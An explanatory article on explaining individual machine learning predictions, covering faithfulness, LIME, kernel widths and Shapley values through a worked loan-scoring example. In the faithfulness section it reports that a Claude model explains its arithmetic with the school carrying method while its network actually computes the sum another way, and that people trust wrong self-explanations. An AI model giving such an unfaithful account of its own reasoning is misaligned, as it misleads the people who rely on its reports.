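# Explaining individual predictions of machine learning models, and testing whether the explanations are faithful

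## What it means to explain one prediction

Explaining an individual prediction means saying why a machine learning model produced a particular output for a particular input, such as why it rated a loan applicant a bad risk or labelled a photograph a husky. This work belongs to a field usually called explainable artificial intelligence (XAI). The field exists because many models return answers without reasons, and the people who act on those answers or are affected by them want reasons. Researchers have developed many methods that supply reasons after a prediction is made, but checking whether those reasons match what the model computed has proved harder than producing them.

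### Trained models and black boxes

A trained model is a function from features to a score. Features are the recorded facts about a case, such as an applicant's income, the brightness of each pixel in an image or the words of a film review. The score might be the probability that the applicant will default. Developers choose the function's general shape, which contains numbers called parameters, and a training procedure adjusts these numbers until the scores fit past cases with known outcomes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

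A black-box model is one whose outputs people can obtain but whose reasons they cannot see. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives two reasons a model can be a black box. The function may be too complicated for anyone to follow, as in a deep neural network, or its owner may keep it secret, as with COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Publishing a secret model's formula might make it understandable, but a large neural network stays opaque even to engineers who have all its parameters.

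Some models need no separate explanation. A decision tree is a series of simple questions, and the path a case takes through them is the reason for its result. Rudin describes a model of three if-then rules, using only age and number of past crimes, that predicted re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She concludes that high-stakes decisions should rest on readable models. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, still prefer readable models wherever they are feasible, but accept that many modern models have no known readable equivalent. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are an obvious example.

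People usually explain such models with a post-hoc explanation, which is computed for an already trained model without changing it. A local explanation covers a single prediction rather than the whole model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, argue for local explanations because nobody knows how to describe a complex model as a whole both accurately and briefly, but its behaviour near one case may be simple enough to report. A feature that matters a great deal across all cases may still be irrelevant to a particular one.

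Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify which patterns of activity inside a network stand for which concepts, and how those patterns combine into an answer. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) distinguishes it from post-hoc explanation because it investigates how a model solves a whole class of problems, whereas a post-hoc method accounts for one output at a time. Moshkovitz and colleagues, however, count the analysis of internal computations as a post-hoc technique, since it too starts from a finished model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, reported in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that its method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts. A person needed several hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words.

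### The forms an explanation takes

There is no agreed definition of an explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to review 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences, and found that only 11% contained a formal definition of their goal. In practice, most local explanations take one of a few forms.

The most common kind of explanation is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate it with a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, each with a weight, and a doctor can compare the list with what she knows about the disease. For an image, each pixel or patch gets a number, and the numbers form a heat map called a saliency map. The map shows where the influential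 pixels are but not what the network does with them. In Rudin's example, the map of the evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map of the evidence that it shows a transverse flute.

An explanation can also name a change that would have altered the outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who is told that the bank refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan if her income had been £45,000. She can understand this without learning how the model works internally. Usually several different changes would have altered a decision, and the smallest is not always the most helpful, because the applicant cannot change some features, such as age.

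A sufficient rule, by contrast, identifies a few facts about the input that keep the prediction the same almost regardless of the rest of the input. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) reports that for one model that classifies reviews as positive or negative, the words "not" and "bad" together almost guaranteed a positive prediction. For another model, trained on loans from the Lending Club website, a FICO score (a standard US credit rating) of 649 or below was enough for the prediction "bad loan".

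A prediction can also be explained by the data the model was trained on. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) ask how a prediction would change if one case had been missing from the training data. In one unexpected result, a training image of a 7 made a model that reads handwritten digits less likely to recognise another 7, because the two shapes had little in common by the model's measure.

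A language model can also follow its answer with a few sentences on why it gave that answer, which *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls a self-explanation. This is the easiest form of explanation to read, but the same process generates both the answer and the explanation, and it has no separate access to how the answer came about.

Whatever its form, a local explanation describes the model rather than the world. If an attribution shows that a short credit history raised an applicant's risk score, it doesn't show whether short histories make people default. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that, for models scientists use to study nature, even a perfectly accurate explanation of a perfectly reliable model could only suggest hypotheses, which would still need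 outside support.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, two virtues of explanations that people tend to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does with the input. Plausibility is how right the explanation looks to a person, and an explanation can have either without the other.

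Anthropic's researchers examined how one of their models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths inside the network. One estimates the sum roughly, the other works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the 1. This explanation is plausible because the sum is correct and most people would use that method, but it doesn't describe what the network did. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing it. Their evidence for the two paths comes from a tracing tool that they acknowledge can introduce artefacts, so the example depends on the tool's accuracy.

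An unfaithful explanation can do harm when someone relies on it to make a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual grounds. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in such a case, worse than an obviously bad one. The risk is strong with written reasons. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite experiments in which people found a language model's self-explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. Self-explanations may improve as models get larger. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit an input to change their own prediction, and larger models did so more reliably.

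An explanation that is faithful but implausible is often the most useful kind. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a medical data set in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis. A faithful explanation of a model trained on this data would list the ID number among the reasons for a prediction. Any doctor would recognize that reason as absurd and so discover the fault in the model.

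### Why there is no answer key

A lender can measure how often its model predicts correctly by waiting to see who repays. But the lender's data doesn't record why the model gave a particular score, so the lender can't check an explanation of that score the same way.

Asking people to fill in that column does not work because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not have needed the explanation. Experts can list the features that ought to matter, but agreement with such a list measures plausibility. If a model refuses a loan for a silly reason, the correct explanation is that silly reason, but it would count as a mistake under the experts' list.

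In one sense, the model itself is a complete account of its prediction, since all its parameters are available. Rudin uses this to criticize the whole practice of explaining models, arguing that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, so nobody would need both. A usable explanation therefore has to leave things out, and there is no recorded standard for which omissions are acceptable. Jacovi and Goldberg draw a milder conclusion, proposing to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask when an explanation is faithful enough for its use.

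Researchers have had to rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes these as proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. The lack of a direct test affects people who use explanation methods in their work. In a small survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 15 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

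### A loan model

Lending illustrates the difficulty because US law requires a lender that turns down an applicant to state the "principal reasons", which must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. A 2026 revision of the regulation left this duty in place (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

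Imagine a lender whose model uses three features, each a number from 0 to 1: a missed payment (a), high debt (b) and a short credit history (c). A value of 1 means that the problem is fully present and 0 that it is absent. The model returns a risk score,

f(a, b, c) = 0.2 + 0.5(a + b − ab) + 0.2c,

and the lender refuses the loan at 0.5 or more. Nothing about this model is a black box. That is its use: with the whole function in view, anyone can compare an explanation with the thing it is meant to explain.

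The expression a + b − ab equals 0 when a and b are both 0, and 1 when either is 1. A missed payment alone therefore adds 0.5 to the score, as does high debt alone, and having both still adds only 0.5.

The applicant has all three problems. Her input is (1, 1, 1) and her score is 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.9, so the lender refuses. To say what raised the score, one needs something to compare it with. A reference input, which much of the literature calls a baseline, is the input that plays this part. For the loan model it is (0, 0, 0), an applicant with none of the problems, who scores 0.2. The gap to explain is 0.7. With each feature either fully present or absent, there are eight possible applicants:

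| Missed payment (a) | High debt (b) | Short history (c) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | grant |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | grant |

Removing the applicant's missed payment leaves her score at 0.9, because the debt still triggers the penalty. Removing only the debt also leaves it at 0.9, because of the missed payment. As Shanklin and colleagues describe for credit decisions generally, when either of two factors is enough for a penalty, replacing them one at a time attributes the penalty to neither. Only removing the short credit history changes the score, from 0.9 to 0.7. Yet an applicant whose only problem is a short history scores 0.4 and gets the loan.

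Suppose we instead start from the reference input and add each problem separately. The missed payment adds 0.5, the debt adds 0.5 and the short history adds 0.2. These effects total 1.2, but the gap to be explained is 0.7, and the three removals totaled only 0.2. All of these figures are correct, and the function is simple enough to fit on one line, yet it is still unclear which feature mattered and which one the lender should name in the letter.

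## Fitting a simple model around one prediction

If a complicated model behaves simply near one input, we can fit a simple model, called a surrogate model, to its outputs for nearby inputs and use the surrogate to explain the prediction. The best-known method of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs only the black-box model's outputs, so it works the same way on a neural network, a decision tree or a model whose owner keeps its workings secret. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) counted more than 21,000 papers that had cited LIME by January 2025.

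### The procedure

LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise and that can each be present or absent. The parts are words in a film review, superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) in a photograph, and features in a loan application. LIME represents the original input as a row of ones, and an altered version has a zero for each missing part. The explanation uses only these parts, even if the black-box model works with something different, such as long lists of numbers that stand for words.

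LIME then switches parts off at random to make a large number of altered versions, often several thousand. It turns each one back into an input the model can read, for example by greying out the missing patches of a photograph, and records the model's score. Versions close to the original count for more than distant ones. The usual rule is an exponential kernel,

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / s²),

where D(x, z) is the distance between the original input x and the altered version z, and s is the kernel width. The original has distance 0 and so a closeness weight of 1. The weight falls towards 0 as the distance grows, and a small s makes it fall faster.

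The last step is to find the surrogate g that makes this quantity as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the black-box model's score for an altered version of the input, z′ is the same version written as ones and zeros, and g(z′) is the surrogate's score for it. The sum penalises mismatches between the two scores, most heavily near the original input, and Ω(g) penalises complexity in the surrogate. The surrogate is usually linear, so its score is a starting value plus a fixed weight for each part that is present, and those weights are the explanation.

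For linear surrogates, Ribeiro and colleagues use a penalty that allows at most K nonzero weights, so the reader sees at most K parts. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak weights to zero, and then refits their weights by weighted least squares. K reflects how much a person is willing to read. If the model relied on twelve words and K is six, the explanation leaves out six of them.

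*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses a step that the public software adds for tables of numbers. By default, the software divides each feature's range into four bins with equal shares of the training data, and a feature counts as present if its altered value stays in the original bin. Two applicants in the same bins therefore get the same explanation, apart from random noise, even if the model scores them differently. Nearly identical applicants can also get quite different explanations if they fall on either side of a bin's edge. In one of the paper's experiments, on a linear model with ten features, going from four bins to five brought every weight close to zero. The input now sat in the middle bin of each feature, where the average value was about the same as the average over the other bins, so there was almost no difference for the weights to reflect.

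### The loan model at three widths

The loan model has only eight on/off combinations, so we can fit the surrogate to all eight scores instead of a sample. The squared distance is the number of features switched off. A combination that lacks one of the applicant's three problems therefore has a closeness weight of exp(−1/s²), one that lacks two has exp(−2/s²), and one that lacks all three has exp(−3/s²).

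With these closeness weights, the share of combinations in which the debt is present is the same whether or not the missed payment is. The fitted weight of the missed payment is then just the weighted average score with it minus the weighted average score without it. A missed payment changes the score only when the debt is absent, and then it adds 0.5. Its fitted weight is therefore 0.5 times the weighted share of combinations without the debt, which works out as

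weight of a = 0.5 / (1 + exp(1/s²)).

High debt gets the same weight, by symmetry. The short history adds 0.2 in every combination, so its weight is 0.2 at any width.

| Kernel width s | Missed payment (a) | High debt (b) | Short history (c) | Starting value | Surrogate's score for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.2 | 0.682 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.2 | 0.467 | 0.936 |
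| very wide | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.325 | 1.025 |

At s = 0.5, nearly all the weight falls on the applicant herself and the three combinations that lack one problem. The surrogate then matches the one-at-a-time removals, in which neither the missed payment nor the debt made any difference. As the kernel widens, combinations without the debt count for more in the fit, and the surrogate gives the missed payment more weight. At a width of about 1.57, the missed payment has the same weight as the short history. If the lender's letter names only one feature (K = 1), that feature is the short history at smaller widths. At larger widths, it is either the missed payment or the debt, chosen at random because the two are tied.

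The quality of the fit isn't enough to choose a kernel width. The narrow surrogate matches the applicant's true score of 0.9 almost exactly, while the surrogate with a very wide kernel gives her 1.025. But the narrow surrogate gives almost no weight to two problems that would each get an applicant refused on their own. Each row of the table is the best linear model for its width, and LIME has no rule for what the width should mean. More samples wouldn't help, because the fit already uses every combination.

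### How wide is local?

Most users use the software's default width, but published accounts of that default differ. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) gives LIME's default as ¾√n for n features, whereas Garreau and von Luxburg give √(0.75n). Published versions of the kernel also differ on whether to divide by s² or 2s². In the loan model, the missed payment's weight ranges from 0.18 to 0.22 across these versions. The short history's weight is 0.2, so the choice of formula determines which of the two appears to be the main reason for the refusal.

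Researchers also disagree about whether the default width is suitable. Shrestha and colleagues argue that it is too large to count as local. They measured LIME's error at six widths, and for one simple model of diabetes data with nine features, it rose from 0.018 at a width of 0.1 to 0.387 at the default. Some of that rise is to be expected, since the test region grew with the width and a model can curve more over a larger region. Garreau and von Luxburg consider the default satisfactory and recommend wide kernels because narrow ones give erratic results. In their experiment on wine data, the feature weights vanished at very small widths and stabilized at large ones. Some changed sign in between, so a feature could count for the prediction at one width and against it at another. They also point out that if the kernel is too wide, the weighting has no effect because every sample counts equally.

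There are good arguments for both closeness and steadiness as criteria, and no outside fact decides between them. *Regional Explanations* (2026) attributes the difficulty to having no known correct explanations to tune the width against. Settings therefore vary in practice. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a width of 0.1 and 200 samples per case, while LIME's software draws 5,000 samples by default.

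An average error over the whole neighbourhood can also hide a poor fit close to the point being explained. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) fitted surrogates to a small neural network around 50 points where it was almost undecided between two classes. The mean squared error was 0.1094 close to the point being explained but 0.0536 over the full neighbourhood, because only about 4% of the samples fell close by. Points on a decision boundary are hard for a simple surrogate to fit, but they are also the points people are most likely to want explained.

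### Different answers from repeated runs

With 30 features there are more than a billion on/off combinations, so LIME has to sample, and two runs on the same prediction can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues described the method as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant samples count for little, but later work doesn't support this in general. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction of a model trained on breast cancer data, and only three features were selected consistently. *Green LIME* (2025) calls instability the most frequent criticism of the method.

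More recent figures look better but can hide changes in which features rank highest. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, compared repeated runs of ordinary linear LIME on eight datasets and found average similarities of 0.98 or higher, where 1 means that the weights always keep the same proportions. Their measure depends mostly on the largest weights and barely changes when features with similar weights swap places. If one run gave the loan applicant's features weights of 0.14, 0.13 and 0.20, and the next gave 0.13, 0.14 and 0.20, the similarity would be 0.999, but a reader who saw only the top two features would get a different list. Burger counted such changes directly on census data and found that drawing a fresh sample from the same neighbourhood of real records changed the top feature in 8% of 250 cases.

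Taking more samples reduces sampling noise, and Garreau and von Luxburg prove that tabular LIME's weights settle on fixed values as the number of samples grows. But every sample requires another query to the black-box model, which takes time. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for one from a large image network. Using fewer queries saves time, though *BayLIME* (2020) reports that it makes repeated runs agree less.

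A user can also fix the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, and *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) lists this among the ways to get consistent results. Fixing the seed makes an explanation repeatable, but another seed might have produced a different list of features. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats sampling variance and sensitivity to LIME's settings as separate sources of uncertainty. The loan model has only the sensitivity to settings, which was enough to reverse the order of its features.

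### Parts, and what replaces them

An explanation can only include parts of the input that someone chose beforehand. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone belongs to the whole picture, so no list of present and absent patches can express the reason for the label. Patch boundaries also matter, because a patch that covers half a dog and some grass can't separate the effect of the dog from that of the grass. Knab and colleagues describe variants that use a separate image model to outline whole objects, and one for music that splits a recording into vocals, drums and piano so that listeners can hear which part mattered.

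When LIME switches off part of an input, the result may also be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. An image with a greyed-out patch or a sentence with missing words can be like this, and the surrogate is then fitted to the model's outputs on unrealistic inputs. Tables have the same problem, because LIME alters each feature separately and ignores how features vary together in real cases. Burger trained a detector of unusual records on the census data, and it flagged 36% of LIME's altered records, compared with 10% of real records it had not seen before.

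*MeLIME* (Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues, 2020) shows how the choice of samples can change an explanation. The researchers trained a network to predict the length of a spiral from the two coordinates of a point on it. At the point they chose, the spiral runs almost horizontally, so a small step along it changes mainly the first coordinate. LIME gave most of the weight to the second. Many of its samples lay off the spiral, where the network had never seen data. When the researchers drew samples that followed the training data, the first coordinate received the most weight, with the correct sign. LIME's explanation may still have accurately described how the network behaves off the spiral. Whether that makes it a bad explanation depends on whether the reader wants to know how the network behaves on inputs that could really occur or on any possible input.

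### Attempts to repair LIME

Knab and colleagues list 48 variants of LIME and sort them by the problem they address and the step they change. Several are meant to make the explanations more stable. S-LIME keeps sampling until the selection of features is statistically reliable. BayLIME lets the user supply prior expectations about the weights, which makes the weights more stable but biases them if the expectations are wrong. DLIME avoids random sampling by using groups of similar training cases, but according to *OptiLIME* (2020), this can fit badly where training cases are scarce. OptiLIME searches for a width that balances a good fit against stable results, but someone still has to decide how much fit to give up for stability.

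Other variants replace the linear surrogate, because no linear model can reproduce some kinds of behaviour, however good the sampling. The loan model, for example, applies the whole penalty if either of two problems is present. If all eight combinations count equally, the best linear surrogate reproduces 73% of the variation in the scores, whereas a small decision tree could reproduce all of it. When Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measured the same share for a neural network on eight datasets, linear surrogates reproduced between 24% and 89% of the variation. Decision trees did better on six of the datasets, most clearly on Californian house prices (89% against 30%), and much worse on the other two. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's own surrogate, a tree with softened splits, beat the linear one on seven. Linear LIME's weights barely changed between runs on datasets where it missed most of what the network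 did, so its explanations can evidently be stable but wrong.

Changing where the samples come from may matter more than changing the surrogate. Standard LIME samples widely and then gives distant points less weight, which leaves few useful ones nearby. LEMON, a variant that keeps the linear surrogate, draws its samples close to the input. In tests by Shrestha and colleagues, this cut the average error by 47%. Their own method adds a surrogate made of joined straight pieces, which brought the reduction to 65%. Both methods had an advantage because the test points came from the same kind of nearby sampling as their training points.

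There is little evidence for most other variants. Knab and colleagues found no public code for about half of the methods, and many papers compared their variant only with standard LIME. A better fit also doesn't guarantee a better explanation, because two surrogates can imitate a model equally well but rank different features first. When Burger shuffled the features of the sampled records independently of one another, the top feature changed in 20% of cases, yet the surrogates predicted the model's outputs almost exactly as well as before.

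The existing theory gives LIME some support in simple cases. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg prove that when the black-box model is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own, although a poor choice of settings can make LIME miss important features. For nonlinear models, the coefficients depend on which altered inputs are counted and how much weight each gets. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, regard this choice as an assumption of the explanation and want studies to report it alongside the result. The weights can also be set without regard to closeness. With one particular set of weights on the combinations of features, the same regression yields Shapley values, which come from a theory of how to divide a total fairly.

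## Dividing a prediction among features with Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published this theory in 1953 to determine how a group that earns money together should divide it when some members contribute more than others. Cooperative game theory, the field that studies such questions, represents the group as a set of players and uses a function v to give the earnings of every possible subgroup, with the empty subgroup earning nothing. A player's marginal contribution to a subgroup is how much its earnings rise when the player joins, which often depends on who is already in it. In the loan model, for example, a missed payment raises the score only if the debt is absent.

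Shapley's solution averages each player's marginal contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. To explain a prediction, researchers treat the features as players and the change in the model's output as the earnings. They also need a value function, a rule that determines the model's output when only some features are known. The simplest rule for the loan model sets every unknown feature to 0, its value in the reference input.

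### The loan model in six orders

The applicant's three problems can be added in six orders. Each order starts from the reference score of 0.2, and each problem gets credit for how much it changes the score when it is added.

| Order of arrival | Missed payment (a) | High debt (b) | Short history (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| a, c, b | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
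| b, c, a | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| c, a, b | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

These averages are the Shapley values. They add up to exactly 0.7, the gap to be explained. The effects of adding each feature separately did not add up to this gap, nor did the effects of removing each one separately.

The 0.25 is the average of 0.5 and 0. Changing only the missed payment never moves the score by 0.25, whether the other problems are fully present or absent. A clean payment record would leave the applicant's score at 0.9, because her debt alone is enough to keep it there.

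With more features, it is easier to count groups than orders. For M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the size of the group. The fraction is the share of orders in which the members of S, and no other features, arrive before i. For the missed payment, the fraction is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for the debt alone, 1/6 for the short history alone and 1/3 for both together. Only the empty group and the short history alone lack the debt, so the result is 0.5 × (1/3 + 1/6) = 0.25, as before.

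Other weights are possible. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compares the Shapley value with several alternatives, including the Banzhaf value, which counts every group equally. The Shapley and Banzhaf values agree on the loan model, but they can differ when three or more features interact. Suppose a lender adds 0.6 to the score only if all three problems are present. Each problem has a Shapley value of 0.2, and the three add up to 0.6. Each Banzhaf value is 0.15, so the three add up to 0.45 and leave 0.15 of the penalty unexplained. For features that belong together, such as several measurements from one sensor, the Owen value averages only over orders that keep those features next to each other.

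### The uniqueness theorem

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), now the best-known use of Shapley values in machine learning. Earlier methods had also used Shapley values to explain predictions, including one that retrained the model for every subset of features. Lundberg and Lee's contribution was to define a wider class of explanations and argue that Shapley values were the only good choice within it. An explanation in this class is a starting value φ₀ plus one number for each feature that is present. The class includes LIME's linear surrogates and two methods for neural networks, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation.

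They asked for three properties:

- Local accuracy: the starting value and the attributions add up to the model's output. If the starting value is the output at the reference input, this is the property that other researchers call completeness.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets 0.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same in every combination, its attribution must not fall.

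According to their theorem, Shapley values are the only explanation in the class with all three properties. They relied on a 1985 game theory result by H. Peyton Young and did not write out a full proof. Van Batenburg (2025) did so in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, and also showed that the theorem is false as stated.

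In his counterexample, we remove the features in a fixed order and credit each with the drop in the prediction when it is removed. If we remove the loan applicant's missed payment first, then her debt and then her short history, the attributions are 0, 0.5 and 0.2. They add up to 0.7, so this explanation has local accuracy. It also has consistency, because each attribution is a single marginal contribution and can't fall if all the marginal contributions rise. But the missed payment gets 0 and the debt gets 0.5, even though they play identical roles in the model.

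The missing condition is symmetry, which requires equal attributions for two features that have the same effect in every combination. Lundberg and Lee thought that symmetry followed from consistency, but van Batenburg found that their argument already assumed symmetry. He also found that their printed formula miscounts when some features are absent from the input. In one example, the attributions add up to 1 although the model's output is 2. In his corrected theorem, Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy local accuracy, missingness, symmetry and consistency, with the last two applied only to the features that are present. The correction doesn't change the loan applicant's values, but it means that symmetry has to be justified separately.

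The theorem also assumes that an explanation should consist of one number per feature, although no such list can express the loan model's either-or penalty. And it assumes that someone has already chosen the value function. Each value function has its own unique Shapley values, and the theorem doesn't determine which value function to use.

### Shapley values by regression

The link with LIME gave Lundberg and Lee a way to calculate Shapley values, which they called Kernel SHAP. It keeps LIME's linear regression but drops the penalty on complexity and replaces the closeness weights with

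π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ],

where k is the number of features present in the combination z′ and C(M, k) is the number of combinations of that size. With three features, the weight is 2/(3 · 1 · 2) = 1/3 for combinations of size one and 2/(3 · 2 · 1) = 1/3 for those of size two. For sizes zero and three, the formula divides by zero. In practice, this infinite weight forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at those two points, which are 0.2 and 0.9 in the loan model. The three feature weights therefore have to add up to 0.7.

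We can do the rest of the fit by hand. Let φₐ be the weight of the missed payment. For an applicant whose only problem is a missed payment, the surrogate's score is 0.2 + φₐ and the true score is 0.7, so the best value of φₐ is 0.5. For an applicant with the other two problems but no missed payment, the surrogate's score is 0.9 − φₐ and the true score is 0.9, so the best value is 0. These two combinations count equally, so the least-squares value is halfway between, at 0.25. The debt gets 0.25 in the same way. For the short history, both combinations give 0.2. The three weights sum to 0.7, as required.

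LIME with a very wide kernel gave the same three weights, but its surrogate overshot the applicant's score. Kernel SHAP avoids that error because its surrogate has to match the model's output both when all features are kept and when none are. The weight it gives each combination of features has little to do with how close that combination is to the applicant. With ten features, a combination that keeps only one of them counts as much as a combination that keeps nine, and 70 times as much as one that keeps five.

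### Reducing the cost

Each extra feature doubles the number of combinations, so computing exact Shapley values for M features requires 2^M values of v. That is eight for the loan model and more than a million for 20 features. If the value function averages over many background cases, each value takes many queries to the model.

The general remedy is to sample, either by drawing random orders and averaging the marginal contributions or by drawing random combinations and fitting the Kernel SHAP regression to them. Lundberg and Lee report that the regression reaches similar accuracy with fewer queries, because each query helps to estimate every feature's value. With either method, the results vary from run to run, as LIME's do. Another option is to treat related features as a single player, which reduces the number of combinations. However, Naudot and colleagues warn against comparing scores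 from different groupings, because each grouping defines a different game.

Exact Shapley values are quick to compute for some kinds of model. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average. TreeSHAP, an algorithm that Lundberg and others later developed for decision trees, uses the fact that only the features tested on the way to a leaf, or final branch, affect whether an input reaches it. The algorithm sends all the combinations of features down the tree together and counts how many of each size reach each leaf, so the work grows with the number of leaves and the square of the depth instead of doubling with every feature. Many tree models add up the outputs of hundreds of trees. TreeSHAP can handle these one tree at a time, because the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the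 Shapley values.

When the original version of TreeSHAP reaches a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. Using this shortcut therefore means using a particular value function.

### What to put in place of an absent feature

The loan calculation compared the applicant with someone who had none of her problems. A lender might prefer to compare her with its applicants in general. Suppose half of all applicants have each problem, independently of the others. The average score is then 0.675, and the gap to explain shrinks from 0.7 to 0.225. The missed payment and the debt now get 0.0625 each, and the short history gets 0.1. The short history now has the largest attribution, although the model and the applicant are the same. Most applicants have a missed payment or high debt, so learning that she does too changes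 the expected score little.

When features depend on each other, we have to make a further choice. Suppose a lender's records contain missed payments (a) and late fees (b), and the lender charges a fee for every missed payment, so b always equals a. Both are 1 for half of all applicants. The model outputs a and ignores b, and we want to explain its prediction for an applicant with a = b = 1.

The marginal, or interventional, value function draws values for the absent features from the whole population, regardless of the known features. The conditional value function draws them only from cases that match those known features.

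| Known features | Output, filling in independently | Output, conditioning on the known features |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0.5 | 1 |
| a and b | 1 | 1 |

The two methods give different expected outputs only when the fee alone is known. Filling in the payment independently of the fee leaves the expected output at 0.5, and averaging over the two possible orders then gives the missed payment 0.5 and the fee 0. With conditioning, the fee implies that the applicant missed a payment, so the expected output rises to 1 and each feature gets 0.25.

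Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function, but their practical methods approximate it by assuming that the features are independent and filling them in independently. The approximation matches the definition when that assumption holds. Otherwise, a user who runs the software may get different values from those the definition specifies.

Janzing and colleagues defended independent filling-in on causal grounds in 2020. According to *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), they consider only the causal link between the model's inputs and its output. Changing one input to a computer program doesn't change the others, so there is no reason to infer the payment from the fee. Conditioning can also give credit to a feature the model never uses, which many people expect to get a Shapley value of 0. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition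 of the Shapley Value* (2023) reports this failure for conditional SHAP but not for the interventional version. Giving credit to an unused feature misleads a developer looking for a fault in the model or an applicant who wants to know what to change.

For other purposes, users want conditioning to give credit to features the model never reads. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) connects conditioning with earlier work by Adler and colleagues on indirect influence. An auditor who suspects that a model uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity would want ethnicity to receive credit even if the model never reads it. Conditioning can also be useful to scientists. In a study that aimed to learn about a blood cancer from patients' gene expression, it identified more of the genuine underlying variables.

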